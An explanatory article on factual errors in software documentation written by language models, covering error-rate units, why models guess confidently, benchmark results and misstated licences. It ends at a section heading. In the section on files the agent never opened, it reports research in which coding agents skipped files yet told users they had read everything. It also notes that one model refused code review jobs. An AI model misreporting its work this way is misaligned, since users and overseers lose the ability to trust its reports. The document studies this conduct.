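# Factual errors in software documentation written by language models

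## What a factual error in software documentation is, and how its rate is counted

Software documentation is the text that explains what a program does, how to install and use it, and on what terms people may share it. Programmers used to write nearly all of it, but a good deal now comes from language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and write by predicting what comes next. Some of what they write is false. A wrong install command may waste an afternoon, and a wrong licence can put a company in breach of copyright. To measure how often such errors occur, researchers have to decide what counts as an error and what to divide the number of errors by. They have made both choices in several ways.

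Take an invented project, trackfold, a small program for people who record their walks and rides. A language model has written its README, the introductory document that most software projects show first:

> trackfold is an elegant command-line tool that joins GPS tracks. Install it with `pip install trackfold-cli`. It reads GPX and FIT files and writes GeoJSON. By default it drops points less than five metres apart, and the `--gap` option changes that distance. It needs Python 3.9 or later. trackfold uses the MIT licence.

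"Elegant" is an opinion. The rest contains nine claims, meaning statements that somebody can check and find true or false. Each claim has a source of truth, which is whatever determines whether it is true.

| Claim | Verdict | Source of truth |
|---|---|---|
| It joins GPS tracks from the command line | True | The code |
| The package name is `trackfold-cli` | False: the name is `trackfold` | PyPI, the public registry of Python packages |
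| It reads GPX files | True | The code |
| It reads FIT files | False: the code has no FIT reader | The code |
| It writes GeoJSON | True | The code |
| The default distance is five metres | True | The code |
| `--gap` changes the distance | True | The code |
| Python 3.9 is enough | False since last month, when the minimum rose to 3.11 | The project's configuration file |
| The licence is MIT | False: the licence file contains the GPL, which has much stricter terms for sharing modified versions | The licence file |

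Four of the nine are false, and all four look perfectly ordinary on the page.

### The documents, and how a model comes to write them

A repository is the folder of code, documents and history that makes up a software project. Comments sit inside its source files, next to the lines they explain, and the README is in the top-level folder. Larger projects add a wiki, which is a set of linked pages on how the parts fit together, and release notes, which list what changed in each version. A comment is usually easy to check because the code it describes is a line or two away, but a sentence in a README may depend on any file in the project or on something outside it.

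The newest kind of document is the context file, usually named something like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. It informs coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and edit a repository by themselves. *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes these files as a persistent memory for the agent; a minimal one covers how to run commands, the code style and the folder layout. Ghimire and Damian (2026) point out in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* that a person who can't find a folder will ask someone. But an agent rereads the file every session and may act on a mistake in it without asking. Agents also help write these files, and about a quarter of the 3,602 that Ghimire and Damian collected were added to their repositories with a visible trace of an agent.

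A model may write any of these documents from memory, using only the user's request and what it learned in training, which stops at a fixed date called the knowledge cutoff. For example, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, asked DeepSeek-V3.2 how to use dotenv-vault-lite, a JavaScript package that does not exist. The model supplied an install command, a list of options and a security tip.

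The model may instead have the repository open, as a coding agent normally does. It can then check most claims, though it still has to look in the right file and read it correctly. Evidence from journalism suggests that a model with the sources available makes different kinds of mistakes. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave three AI tools up to 300 documents about the American legal fight over TikTok and asked for the kind of summary a reporter might want. The tools seldom invented names or numbers. Their errors were mostly confident descriptions that the documents did not support and individual opinions presented as general facts. A similar error in software documentation would be a README that presents an experimental option as the recommended one.

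### Where the boundary of "error" lies

A factual error is a claim that its source of truth contradicts. "Hallucination" is a narrower term for a statement the model makes with no basis in its input or in the world. For code, Dasu and colleagues propose asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the program without changing what it depends on. A debugger could fix an off-by-one mistake this way, but not an import of a nonexistent module, because somebody has to replace the module itself. By analogy, `trackfold-cli` is a hallucination, whereas misreading a default of five metres as six would be an ordinary error. Either kind can occur even when the code works. In 43% of the hallucinations that Dasu and colleagues collected from 17 open-weight models, the code could compile and run, and only a comment, a name or the explanation was false.

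An omission is a different fault from a factual error. If trackfold overwrites its input files and the README doesn't warn of this, the omission could do more damage than the wrong package name, but it doesn't make any sentence in the README untrue. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of documentation changes by coding agents, counts the two faults separately. It found that 36.6% of 1,267 submissions misstated an interface or a behaviour, and 45.5% left out a step or decision that readers needed. Scoring only one of them can mislead, because a model can keep its error rate down by writing less. In *RubberDuckBench* (2026), where models answered questions about code, most of the models with the fewest hallucinations also had lower overall scores, mainly because they left things out.

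An incomplete list is sometimes an error and sometimes intended. The documentation of Spring Boot, a widely used Java framework, listed the common login providers that it supports but left out X (formerly Twitter). *READU* (Baek, Krampf and Pradel, 2026) counts this omission as a bug, which is reasonable because readers will take such a list as complete. But in 14 of the 81 false alarms from the paper's README checker, the writers had deliberately given only examples or a partial list.

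A stale claim was true when its author wrote it and became false when the software changed, like the Python version in the trackfold README. Bug reports have long separated stale claims from plain errors. *Demystifying Issues, Causes and Solutions in LLM Open-Source Projects* (2024), for example, has separate categories for incorrect and outdated content, alongside incomplete and missing documentation. The distinction matters for blame and for prevention, because checking a document on the day it appears catches only the claims that are already wrong. Ghimire and Damian estimate that 56% of the wrong file and folder paths in context files were wrong from the start and 44% went stale. A model writing from memory can also repeat a fact that was true of an older version but is already out of date, and that claim counts as wrong from the start.

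Only a factual claim, such as "twice as fast as version 1", can be a factual error. Poor style and opinions, including praise like "fast", don't count. Rules are harder to classify. "Never import server code in the client" may describe how the code is or how the team wants it to be, and context files often don't make clear which. The right reading depends only on what the maintainer meant.

Automatic checkers can test only some of the claims in documentation. *When CONTRIBUTING Files Fall Short* (2026) describes a verifier for contribution guidelines that handles eight types of claim, including file paths, issue labels, scripts and version numbers. It marks a passage "unverified" if it finds nothing it can test or too little evidence. A passage marked "supported" may still contain sentences that the verifier did not check. An error rate from such a tool applies only to the types of claim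 it can check and should not be used as the rate for the whole document.

Baek and colleagues also divide inconsistencies by where the contradicting fact lies. An internal inconsistency is a mismatch between a document and something else in the same repository. For instance, a guide in the Linux documentation still described a field named `mmap` after a programmer had renamed it `mmap_prepare`. Two documents can also contradict each other, as when the Italian page of Linux requirements kept Rust 1.78.0 after the English page had moved to 1.85.0. An external inconsistency is a mismatch with a fact outside the repository, such as an install command that fetches a script from a dead web address. In the trackfold README, the claims about the licence, the FIT files and the Python version are internal, and the claim about the package name is external. External claims are harder to maintain because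 they can become false even when nobody changes the project.

### Errors per what?

Four of the nine claims in the trackfold README are wrong, so its error rate per claim is 44%. Four of its six sentences contain an error, so the rate per sentence is 67%. The rate per document is 100%, because the README is one document and it contains an error. All three numbers are correct, and any of them could appear in an abstract as "the error rate".

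Published error rates differ in what they count. *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (2026) counts single requirements, short statements of what a program does, and finds 6.1% of them false. *RubberDuckBench* counts whole answers and finds a hallucination in 58.3%. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) also counts whole responses, but treats only code that uses nonexistent library features as an error, and reports rates of 8.1% to 40%. These numbers can't be used to rank the systems. A rate per comment is usually close to a rate per claim, since most comments make only one or two claims. A rate per project can be far higher, because one bad comment among hundreds is enough for the project to count as containing an error.

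Some document-level scores do not count factual errors. *Remember Your Trace* (2026) describes a system that documents whole repositories and gives each document a pass or a fail. Its developers inspected 29 documents that never passed and found no critical factual errors.

Counting per claim instead of per answer can reverse the ranking of two models. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) reports both rates for systems that answer legal questions from retrieved texts. On questions about European data protection law, with the same search method, GPT-4 had a lower rate per claim than Mixtral-8x7B (2.9% against 3.4%) but a higher rate per answer (30.9% against 20.1%). GPT-4's answers were longer, averaging 13.5 claims against 10.1, so each had more chances to contain an error.

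### From claims to documents

A short formula connects the two units. Let *p* be the probability that a single claim is wrong and *n* the number of claims in the document. Each claim is right with probability 1 − *p*. If the errors are independent, all *n* claims are right with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A low error rate per claim can still leave more than half of documents with at least one error. If a README makes 40 claims and each has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.98^40, or about 45%. About 55% of such READMEs therefore contain at least one error. At 0.2% per claim, about 8% do.

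The chance that a document contains an error depends as much on its length as on its accuracy. If the error rate is halved to 1% and the document is doubled to 80 claims, the chance of at least one error is again 55%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a similar effect in conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response.

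The formula can also be used to calculate the rate per claim from the share of documents with an error, but only if *n* is known. If 55% of documents contain an error, the rate per claim is 2% for documents of 40 claims and nearly 8% for documents of 10. Both rates must also count the same kind of error. A 2025 chart from OpenAI shows that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect and 4.8% of its responses had an error, at seven or eight claims per response. If errors were independent, that rate per claim would produce an error in nearly 30% of responses, but the chart's response figure counts only major errors.

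Independence is a strong assumption because it means that an error in one claim does not change the probability of errors in the others, which is rarely true of documentation. A model that has the package name wrong will probably repeat it in the upgrade command, the import line and the usage example. Suppose that the 40 claims fall into ten groups of four, and that each group has a 2% chance of being entirely wrong and is otherwise entirely right. The rate per claim is still 2%, but the probability that the document contains an error is only 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. The same expected number of errors is concentrated in fewer documents, so an affected README contains more than four errors on average, compared with between one and two under independence.

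Differences between projects have a similar effect. If half of all READMEs have an error rate of 4% per claim and the other half have none, the average is 2% and about 40% of the documents contain an error. In the requirements study, 6 of 58 requirements were false in one project and 1 of 56 in the other, a large difference, but seven errors are too few to support a firm conclusion. In principle, an average of 2% over documents of 40 claims could mean that 2% of documents are wrong in every claim, that 80% contain one error each, or anything in between.

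In practice, errors cluster. One of the systems that Das and colleagues tested, which used GPT-5, made 51 unsupported or contradicted claims in 149 answers. If these had been scattered at random, about 29% of the answers would have contained at least one, but only 20% did. Part of the gap arises because answers vary in length and longer ones contain more errors. The tools that Hagar and colleagues tested made errors in 12 of 40 responses, and Gemini's faulty responses contained four hallucinations on average. Missing paths in context files also cluster. Ghimire and Damian's script failed to find 5.3% of the paths, though fewer than half of those were real errors. The median project had nine path claims. If missing paths were scattered at random, a project of that size would have a 39% chance of at least one, but only 28% of projects had any.

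Because errors cluster, the chance that a README with 40 claims and a 2% error rate contains at least one error is probably below 55%. Clustering also means that once a reader finds a mistake in a file, the rest of that file is more likely to be wrong than the average rate suggests.

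## Why language models state wrong facts with confidence

A language model can write a false install command as fluently as a true one. The form of the command is easy to learn because it appears in thousands of READMEs, but the package name may appear in only one or two places. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident errors to both stages of training. In pretraining, developers fit the model to a huge body of text, so it gives high probability to the kind of thing people write. In post-training, they adjust it to give useful answers, partly by rewarding answers that score well.

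Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, and all were wrong.

### Facts that occur once or never in the training text

A model that has seen enough Python projects can tell that a file ending in `.py` contains Python code, because that fact follows a pattern. Other facts are arbitrary, such as which port a small server program listens on. Nothing about the program determines whether it uses port 7412 or port 9038, so a model that has not seen the number can only guess.

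Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how often a model will be asked for a fact it has never seen. They count the facts that occur exactly once in its training text. Suppose the text contains ten statements of default ports. Five concern one popular server, three concern another, and two concern small programs that are mentioned once each. The singleton rate is the number of facts stated once divided by the total number of statements, which here is 20%. This is also the estimated chance that the next question concerns a program the model has never seen. If many programs have appeared only once, many others have probably not appeared at all. The model has no port to recall for those programs, and with thousands of possible numbers, nearly every guess is wrong.

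The theorem states this as a lower limit. For any method of training on *N* statements, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

*s* is the singleton rate, *E* is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures how far the model is from calibrated. In a calibrated model, probabilities match frequencies, so about 70% of the statements it rates at 70% are true. For ten statements, the correction terms are so large that the formula gives no information. For 100 million statements, with the same 20% singleton rate and 1,000 wrong answers per question, the two middle terms come to 0.2 and 1.5 percentage points. If people asked about programs as often as the training text mentions them, a calibrated model would then be wrong on at least 18% of questions.

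Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) restates it more directly: a calibrated model's hallucination rate is roughly the total probability of the facts missing from its training data.

A model could avoid all these errors by always answering "I don't know". But pretraining steers models away from this, because people who write about a server's port nearly always state a number, and a model that never did would fit the training text badly. Kalai and colleagues stress that the limit applies to models fresh from pretraining. A program that gave stored answers to a fixed list of questions and declined all others would never hallucinate.

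The theorem assumes that the facts have no pattern and that the training text is correct. Software facts are often partly predictable, since a package usually has the same name as its project, so the formula can't be used to calculate an error rate for READMEs. The theorem does suggest that a model will often be wrong about a program with one page on the web, but seldom about the default port of a famous database, which thousands of pages repeat. Company software is the extreme case. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) lists private code and proprietary programming interfaces among the places where hallucination is more likely, because too little of them appears in training data.

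### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Post-training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Suppose a test asks for the oldest Python version that trackfold supports, and the model's best candidate, 3.9, has a 30% chance of being right. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Guessing 3.9 therefore scores 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than declining to answer.

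A penalty changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs *k* points and the guess is right with probability *p*, the expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *k*

and guessing pays only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*).

| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
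| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state a confidence threshold *t* in their instructions and set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*), so that guessing pays exactly when the model is more than *t* confident. A threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3. (The paper prints 2 at this point, which doesn't agree with its own formula.)

Of the ten popular benchmarks that the paper reviews, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may score it lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. One of the nine is SWE-bench, a test of software repair in which a patch either passes the project's tests or fails. Model developers who want to rank well on leaderboards therefore have a reason to prefer a model that always answers.

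This argument about incentives shows what a good test-taker would do, but it does not measure how many real errors come from the scoring. Some evidence fits it. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which the paper reprints, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred answers. Kalai and colleagues also cite a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and others as evidence that a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, help predict whether the answer is right. So a model may state an answer with certainty even when its activations contain usable information that the answer is doubtful.

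### The pull towards the usual value

In the port example, every number was equally likely. In practice, some values are more common than others in documentation, and a model that lacks the true value has usually learned the common one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of small web servers use port 8080, 25% use 3000 and 15% use 5000. A model that has learned these shares but has no information about the particular server will be right most often if it always answers 8080, which is correct in 60% of cases. Picking at random in proportion to the shares would be correct in only 44.5%.

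Guessing the usual value lowers the error rate, but every error then replaces an unusual value with the usual one. A server with an unusual port gets the usual port in its README, and a project with an unknown licence tends to get the MIT licence. These errors are hard to spot because an experienced reader expects the usual value.

A model may also favour familiar text when it has the correct text in front of it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave a model a file containing a mathematical proof with one faulty step and asked it to check the proof. When the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form without mentioning the change. It also reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. Smyth and colleagues' interpretation is that the model recognised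 a familiar argument and did not check the one in the file, but they do not report how often this happened. The equivalent in documentation would be a README that gives a timeout as the more familiar 30 seconds when the configuration file sets it to 3.

### Facts that changed after the knowledge cutoff

Software keeps changing after a model's knowledge cutoff. For example, after the Linux project raised its minimum Rust version, any model with an earlier cutoff could only give an outdated version when asked for the requirement from memory.

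Rare facts and outdated facts call for different remedies. A model that has seen a port number once or never may assign a low probability to its guess. An outdated version number may have appeared on hundreds of pages, all correct when written, so the model can be 95% confident in it and still be well calibrated relative to its training text. Even a penalty of nine points for a wrong answer would not stop it from answering. A training cutoff shortly after the change may not help much either, because most pages about the project will still have the old number.

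People who ask for installation instructions usually want the current version but seldom say so. Tests of factual recall hardly measure how models handle such requests. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 6,000 questions, of which fewer than 2% concern information that first became public in 2025. The questions also include any version number needed to make the answer unambiguous.

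### Files the agent never opened

A coding agent can read the port number from the source code if it opens the right file. Smyth and colleagues measured how often agents read everything they were asked to read, and what they told the user when they hadn't. They wrote five review jobs with between 100 and 519 files each, including a security audit of a billing service, a decision on whether to release a payments service, and a planning brief for a software team. Every job was short enough for each of the eight commercial models to take in at once. These models ran in their makers' command-line tools, such as Claude Code and Codex, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs that involved code, which left 1,140 runs.

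The researchers counted a file as opened if even one line unique to that file reached the agent. A script identified the opened files from the log of the agent's actions, and a language model compared the result with the agent's final report. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything. It did not mention the gap in another 27.5% and disclosed it in the remaining 19.6%. The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report, counting both false claims and silence, ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

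The paper deliberately reproduces transcripts that are clear cases. Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 files of proofs in full, but it had opened only one. Claude Opus 5 said that it had read all 221 modules of the payments service, "not a sample", but it had never opened 46 of them, including one with a bug that its review missed. Other reports were literally true. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled" all 221 modules, which a reader could easily take to mean that it had read them, but it had not opened 85.

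The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of these defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%.

Smyth and colleagues offer an explanation similar to the one about exam scores. If the people or programs that grade an agent in training see only its final report, the agent may get a lower mark for admitting gaps than for claiming the work is complete. They did not test this, but they note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and that OpenAI then trained models to admit failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that change and still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs.

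The rates come from long reviews that the researchers deliberately made demanding, so they should not be taken as rates for documentation. But writing a wiki for a large project requires the same kind of reading. An agent that opens 175 of 221 modules must either leave out the other 46 or describe them from their names and what such modules usually do. If it describes them this way, it again tends towards the usual value, and readers can't tell from the finished page which descriptions came from code.

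### How often current models are wrong from memory

*AA-Omniscience* tests what a model can recall without access to search or files. Only an expert should know the answers to its questions. One question is which type of error JavaScript throws when a program applies the `delete` operator to `super.prop`. The model is instructed to answer only if it is confident, and a second model marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so each incorrect answer cancels out a correct one.

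When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best score was 4.8. GPT-5 at its high setting answered 39% of the questions correctly and about 49% incorrectly. Scores have risen a great deal since. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released a revision, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy. On this version, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46.

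Models with similar scores can behave very differently. Claude Fable 5.1 has the most correct answers, 68%, but its score of 46 means that about 22% of its answers are wrong. It declines or gets only partly right the remaining 10%. The published figures for Gemini 4 Carbon imply that about 59% of its answers are correct and 5% are wrong, with over a third declined or partly right. With no penalty for errors, Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher, by 68 to 59. With a penalty of one point per error it scores lower, by 46 to 54, and with a penalty of three it would score 2 to Gemini's 45 or so. For documentation that nobody will check, the higher penalty probably better reflects the harm that errors do.

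The "hallucination rate" on the same leaderboard is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 has a rate of roughly 70%, although it gives a wrong answer to only about 22% of all questions. A model can also have a low rate while knowing very little. On the older question set of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%. A model that small can have learned few of the answers, so it must decline nearly every question.

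A newer version of a model may also guess more than the one before. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, when answering from memory, Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower than that of Mythos 5.

Software engineering is one of the benchmark's six subject areas, with a breakdown by programming language. Artificial Analysis scales those scores relative to the other models, so they can rank models but do not give an error rate for software facts. The overall figures don't predict error rates in READMEs either, because the benchmark selects difficult questions.

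Models make far fewer demonstrable errors when they choose what to write about. For *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, wrote roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory. Another model extracted up to ten claims per article and compared them with Wikipedia. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, it found 68.4% of claims supported and only 1.2% refuted. Wikipedia did not contain enough information to decide the other 30.5%, so the true share of false claims could be well above 1.2%. A human annotator who rechecked 99 verdicts mostly agreed about which claims were supported and which were undecided.

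Much of the gap between this result and the exam scores is probably because an exam sets the facts a model must supply, while a model writing an encyclopedia article can leave out a date it hasn't learned. A README leaves less choice, because readers expect an install command, a minimum version and a licence, and a model that follows the usual layout will fill in each one whether or not it has learned the answer.

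### What search and file access fix

Of these causes, rare and outdated facts matter mostly for a chatbot working from memory, because current coding agents can search the web and read the project's files. An agent that looks up the port in the source code and the current version in the package registry does not need to have seen either in training. Reading also made a large difference in the overclaiming study, where agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when all the relevant lines had reached them and 1.8% of the time when they had not.

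In a second experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade the agent to hand parts of the job to subagents, which are copies that it directs. Requiring subagents raised the share of lines read from 67.0% to 87.3% and the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. Misleading reports fell from 46% of all runs to about 30%, but among the reviews that were still incomplete, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

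Search tools help only if the agent uses them, and an agent that is confident in a wrong answer has little reason to. Jackson and colleagues, discussing tools in general, point out that a model that misjudges its own knowledge may search when it doesn't need to and fail to search when it does. The risk is greatest with outdated facts, because the model's confidence in them can be high. Kalai and colleagues add that when a search finds nothing useful, ordinary scoring still rewards guessing. Searching also doesn't prevent miscounting. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, even though the word was in front of it. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems step by step, counted the letters reliably. A README's claim that a program supports 14 file formats depends on the same sort of counting.

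The coding agents in *DoGBench* could read the project they were documenting, but more than a third of their submissions still contained a misstatement.

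## Misstated licences

Most projects keep their licence in a file named LICENSE in their top folder, so it should be one of the easiest facts in a README to get right. A model that writes from memory can still get it wrong because it doesn't read that file, and a coding agent that looks for the file may find it missing, out of date or inconsistent with the rest of the project.

By default, copyright law allows only the author to copy, change or distribute a program. A licence gives others permission to do so on certain terms. Permissive licences such as MIT, BSD and Apache 2.0 require little more than keeping the author's notice and the licence text with every copy. Copyleft licences, chiefly the GPL family, also require anyone who distributes a modified version, or a larger program that includes the code, to release it under the same licence. Weak copyleft licences such as the LGPL apply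 this requirement to the original code but not to the surrounding program. Companies that sell closed-source software usually avoid copyleft code, and they rely on the licence lines in documentation to identify it.

### Where a project records its licence

The LICENSE file normally contains the licence's full legal text. The README and the package metadata, such as the `package.json` file of a JavaScript project, usually give only the licence's name. A source file may also begin with a comment, called a header, that names its licence. GitHub identifies the licence from the LICENSE file and shows it as a label on the project's page.

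The full licence text is normally the source of truth for a project as a whole, because it contains the permission and its conditions. File headers matter when people copy single files from one project to another, but many files have none. *License Compliance in Open Source Cybersecurity Projects* (2026), which covers 334 packages, reports that 39% of 151,187 files had neither a copyright notice nor a reference to a licence, and another 16% had only a copyright notice.

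Even before language models wrote READMEs, a repository's licence file, README and GitHub label did not always name the same licence. *Open Source License Inconsistencies on GitHub* (Wolter, Barcomb and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,000 repositories as they stood in April 2020 and found a mismatch in 56 of them (5.6%). This is the nearest available figure to a human error rate for licence lines, although it doesn't show which place was wrong.

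Disagreement between the top level and the code was much more common. Two licence scanners, which search files for licence texts and names, together found it in 42% of the repositories. Much of this is harmless, since an MIT project may include a BSD file without breaking either licence. Copyleft code in a project that declares a permissive licence is more serious. According to the paper's introduction, this occurs in about ten percent of all the repositories, but according to its abstract, it occurs in about ten percent of the half with a disagreement, or about five percent of the total. The scanners also missed a quarter of the licences in a sample of files checked by hand, so the true figures are uncertain. MIT projects seem especially prone to the problem. *From One to Hundreds* (2020) found inconsistent licences in 372 of 947 JavaScript projects that contained several licences, and 309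 of the 372 declared MIT.

One such case caused an emergency in March 2021. The Ruby library mimemagic, which identifies file types, declared the MIT licence. *License Incompatibilities in Software Ecosystems* (2022) explains that it contained an XML file from another project licensed under GPL-2.0. According to Wolter and colleagues, a merge tool had removed the file's copyright notice. The web framework Ruby on Rails depended on mimemagic, and the problem affected an estimated 577,000 repositories. A coding agent that read mimemagic's licence file that winter would have written "MIT", so even a README that agrees with the LICENSE file can mislead users about the code's licence.

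### Naming the wrong licence

Nobody appears to have measured how often language models misstate the licence of a project the user names. The closest test is *LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which asked models for the licence of open-source code they had just reproduced.

The researchers first had to decide when a model had reproduced code and when it had merely written something similar. Copyright law has a comparable test, "striking similarity", for works so alike that independent creation is implausible. To turn this into numbers, they used WizardCoder, a model whose training data is public, and had it complete 10,000 Python functions from that data and 10,000 that it had not seen. They settled on four conditions:

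- the original function body has more than ten lines;
- its cyclomatic complexity, a count based on the decision points in the code, is above three;
- the two texts score above 0.6 on at least one of three similarity measures;
- at least one comment is identical.

Twenty-four of WizardCoder's outputs met all four conditions, and every one came from the training data. In a second round, with new functions and an additional model, 33 outputs met them, again all from the training data. Five developers and three lawyers then compared these 33 pairs without knowing their origin. On average, a reviewer ruled out independent creation for 32 of them. The test is deliberately strict, so it probably misses many copies.

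For the benchmark, Xu and colleagues chose 4,187 functions from widely reused Python files with a licence in the header. About 73% had permissive licences and the rest had copyleft ones. Fourteen models received the opening of each function and wrote the body. Whenever the result was strikingly similar to the original, the researchers then asked the model which licence applied.

| Model | Strikingly similar functions | Right licence, permissive code | Right licence, copyleft code |
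|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral-22B | 91 | 77% of 87 | 0 of 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 | 71% of 79 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 85% of 41 | 0 of 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41 | 62% of 39 | 0 of 2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 37 | 0% of 36 | 0 of 1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 20 | 95% of 20 | no cases |
| All 14 models | 435 | about 61% of 410 | 2 of 25 |

The gap between permissive and copyleft code is large, but 25 copyleft cases across all the models are too few for a reliable rate. Xu and colleagues suspect that some companies filter their models' output to avoid admitting that code came from a copyleft project. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o's results may reflect a bias towards the most common licence more than any memory of where the code came from. Apache 2.0 covers 84% of the permissive functions in the benchmark, so a program that always replied "Apache 2.0" would get about 84% of them right and every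 copyleft function wrong. GPT-4o's results are almost identical, at 85% and zero. The paper does not test either explanation.

The accuracy figures also give zero for both a missing licence and a false one, though only the false one would put an error in a README. The benchmark's overall score is even harder to interpret, because it treats accuracy as perfect when a model produced no cases to judge. CodeQwen1.5 named the right licence for 24% of its permissive cases, had no copyleft cases and scored 0.78. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the right licence for 71% of its permissive cases but scored only 0.57, because it was right in just two of its five copyleft cases. All 14 models have since been replaced by stronger ones, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

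Asking an assistant where its code came from is unreliable. Bifolco, Cassieri and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?* that assistants asked for sources often replied that they had written the code themselves. Bing CoPilot supplied links along with its code, while Gemini needed a follow-up request for "more information" in 140 of 278 queries. The share of links that were relevant was 66% for Bing CoPilot and 28% for Gemini.

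Looking up the licence works better. *CodeGenLink* (Bifolco, Annicchiarico and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the web for code resembling the generated code. If the match is on GitHub, the tool gets the project's licence from GitHub or, if that fails, runs a classifier on the licence file. In two tests, 17 of the 240 licences it reported (7%) were wrong. Many of the errors came from web pages whose licence covered the page's text but not the code on it. The tool found no licence for more than half of the links, often because they led to blogs and tutorials.

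### A licence announced without a licence file

danb.me's *LLMs are Directing Open Source Licensing* describes a new pattern that a moderator of r/opensource, a Reddit forum, noticed in projects posted there. Their READMEs ended with a short section that named the MIT licence and linked to a LICENSE file, but the file was frequently missing. The moderator saw this many times a week, always in a similar format and always with MIT. Several authors confirmed, when asked, that they had used a language model.

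The moderator's observation does not give a rate, because the moderator did not count the projects without the fault and posts to one forum are not a representative sample. The suggested cause is still plausible. MIT is the most common licence on GitHub, and the standard wording includes a link to LICENSE, so a model can produce the whole section without creating the file.

If a model writes a README that says a project is under the MIT licence and links to a licence file that doesn't exist, the link is a factual error. The word "MIT" is harder to judge. Only the author can grant a licence, so its accuracy depends on what the author intended, and an author who accepted the README without reading it may not have intended anything. The model's guess is then the only public record of the project's terms.

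People left out licence texts before language models did. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) looked for the full licence text in projects labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD. It was missing from 8.1% of 16,408 GitHub applications, some of which may have been written with language models. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models and datasets, it was missing from 95.8% of 4,077 models and 96.5% of 1,015 datasets. The difference probably has to do with the sites' design. Hugging Face shows the licence as a tag that the uploader enters in the README, while GitHub projects usually keep it in a separate file.

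The missing text matters because all three licences require anyone who redistributes the work to pass on the licence text and the copyright notice, and they can't pass on a text that the project never included. One popular text-matching model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has an Apache 2.0 tag but no licence text, and 907 applications in the audit depend on it. Jewitt and colleagues, who note that they are not lawyers, argue that such reuse may fall outside the licence, which would leave users without permission. Adding the text is not always enough. The licence file of Google's bert-base-uncased names no copyright holder, so users don't know whose notice to keep.

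### An old licence after the project has changed it

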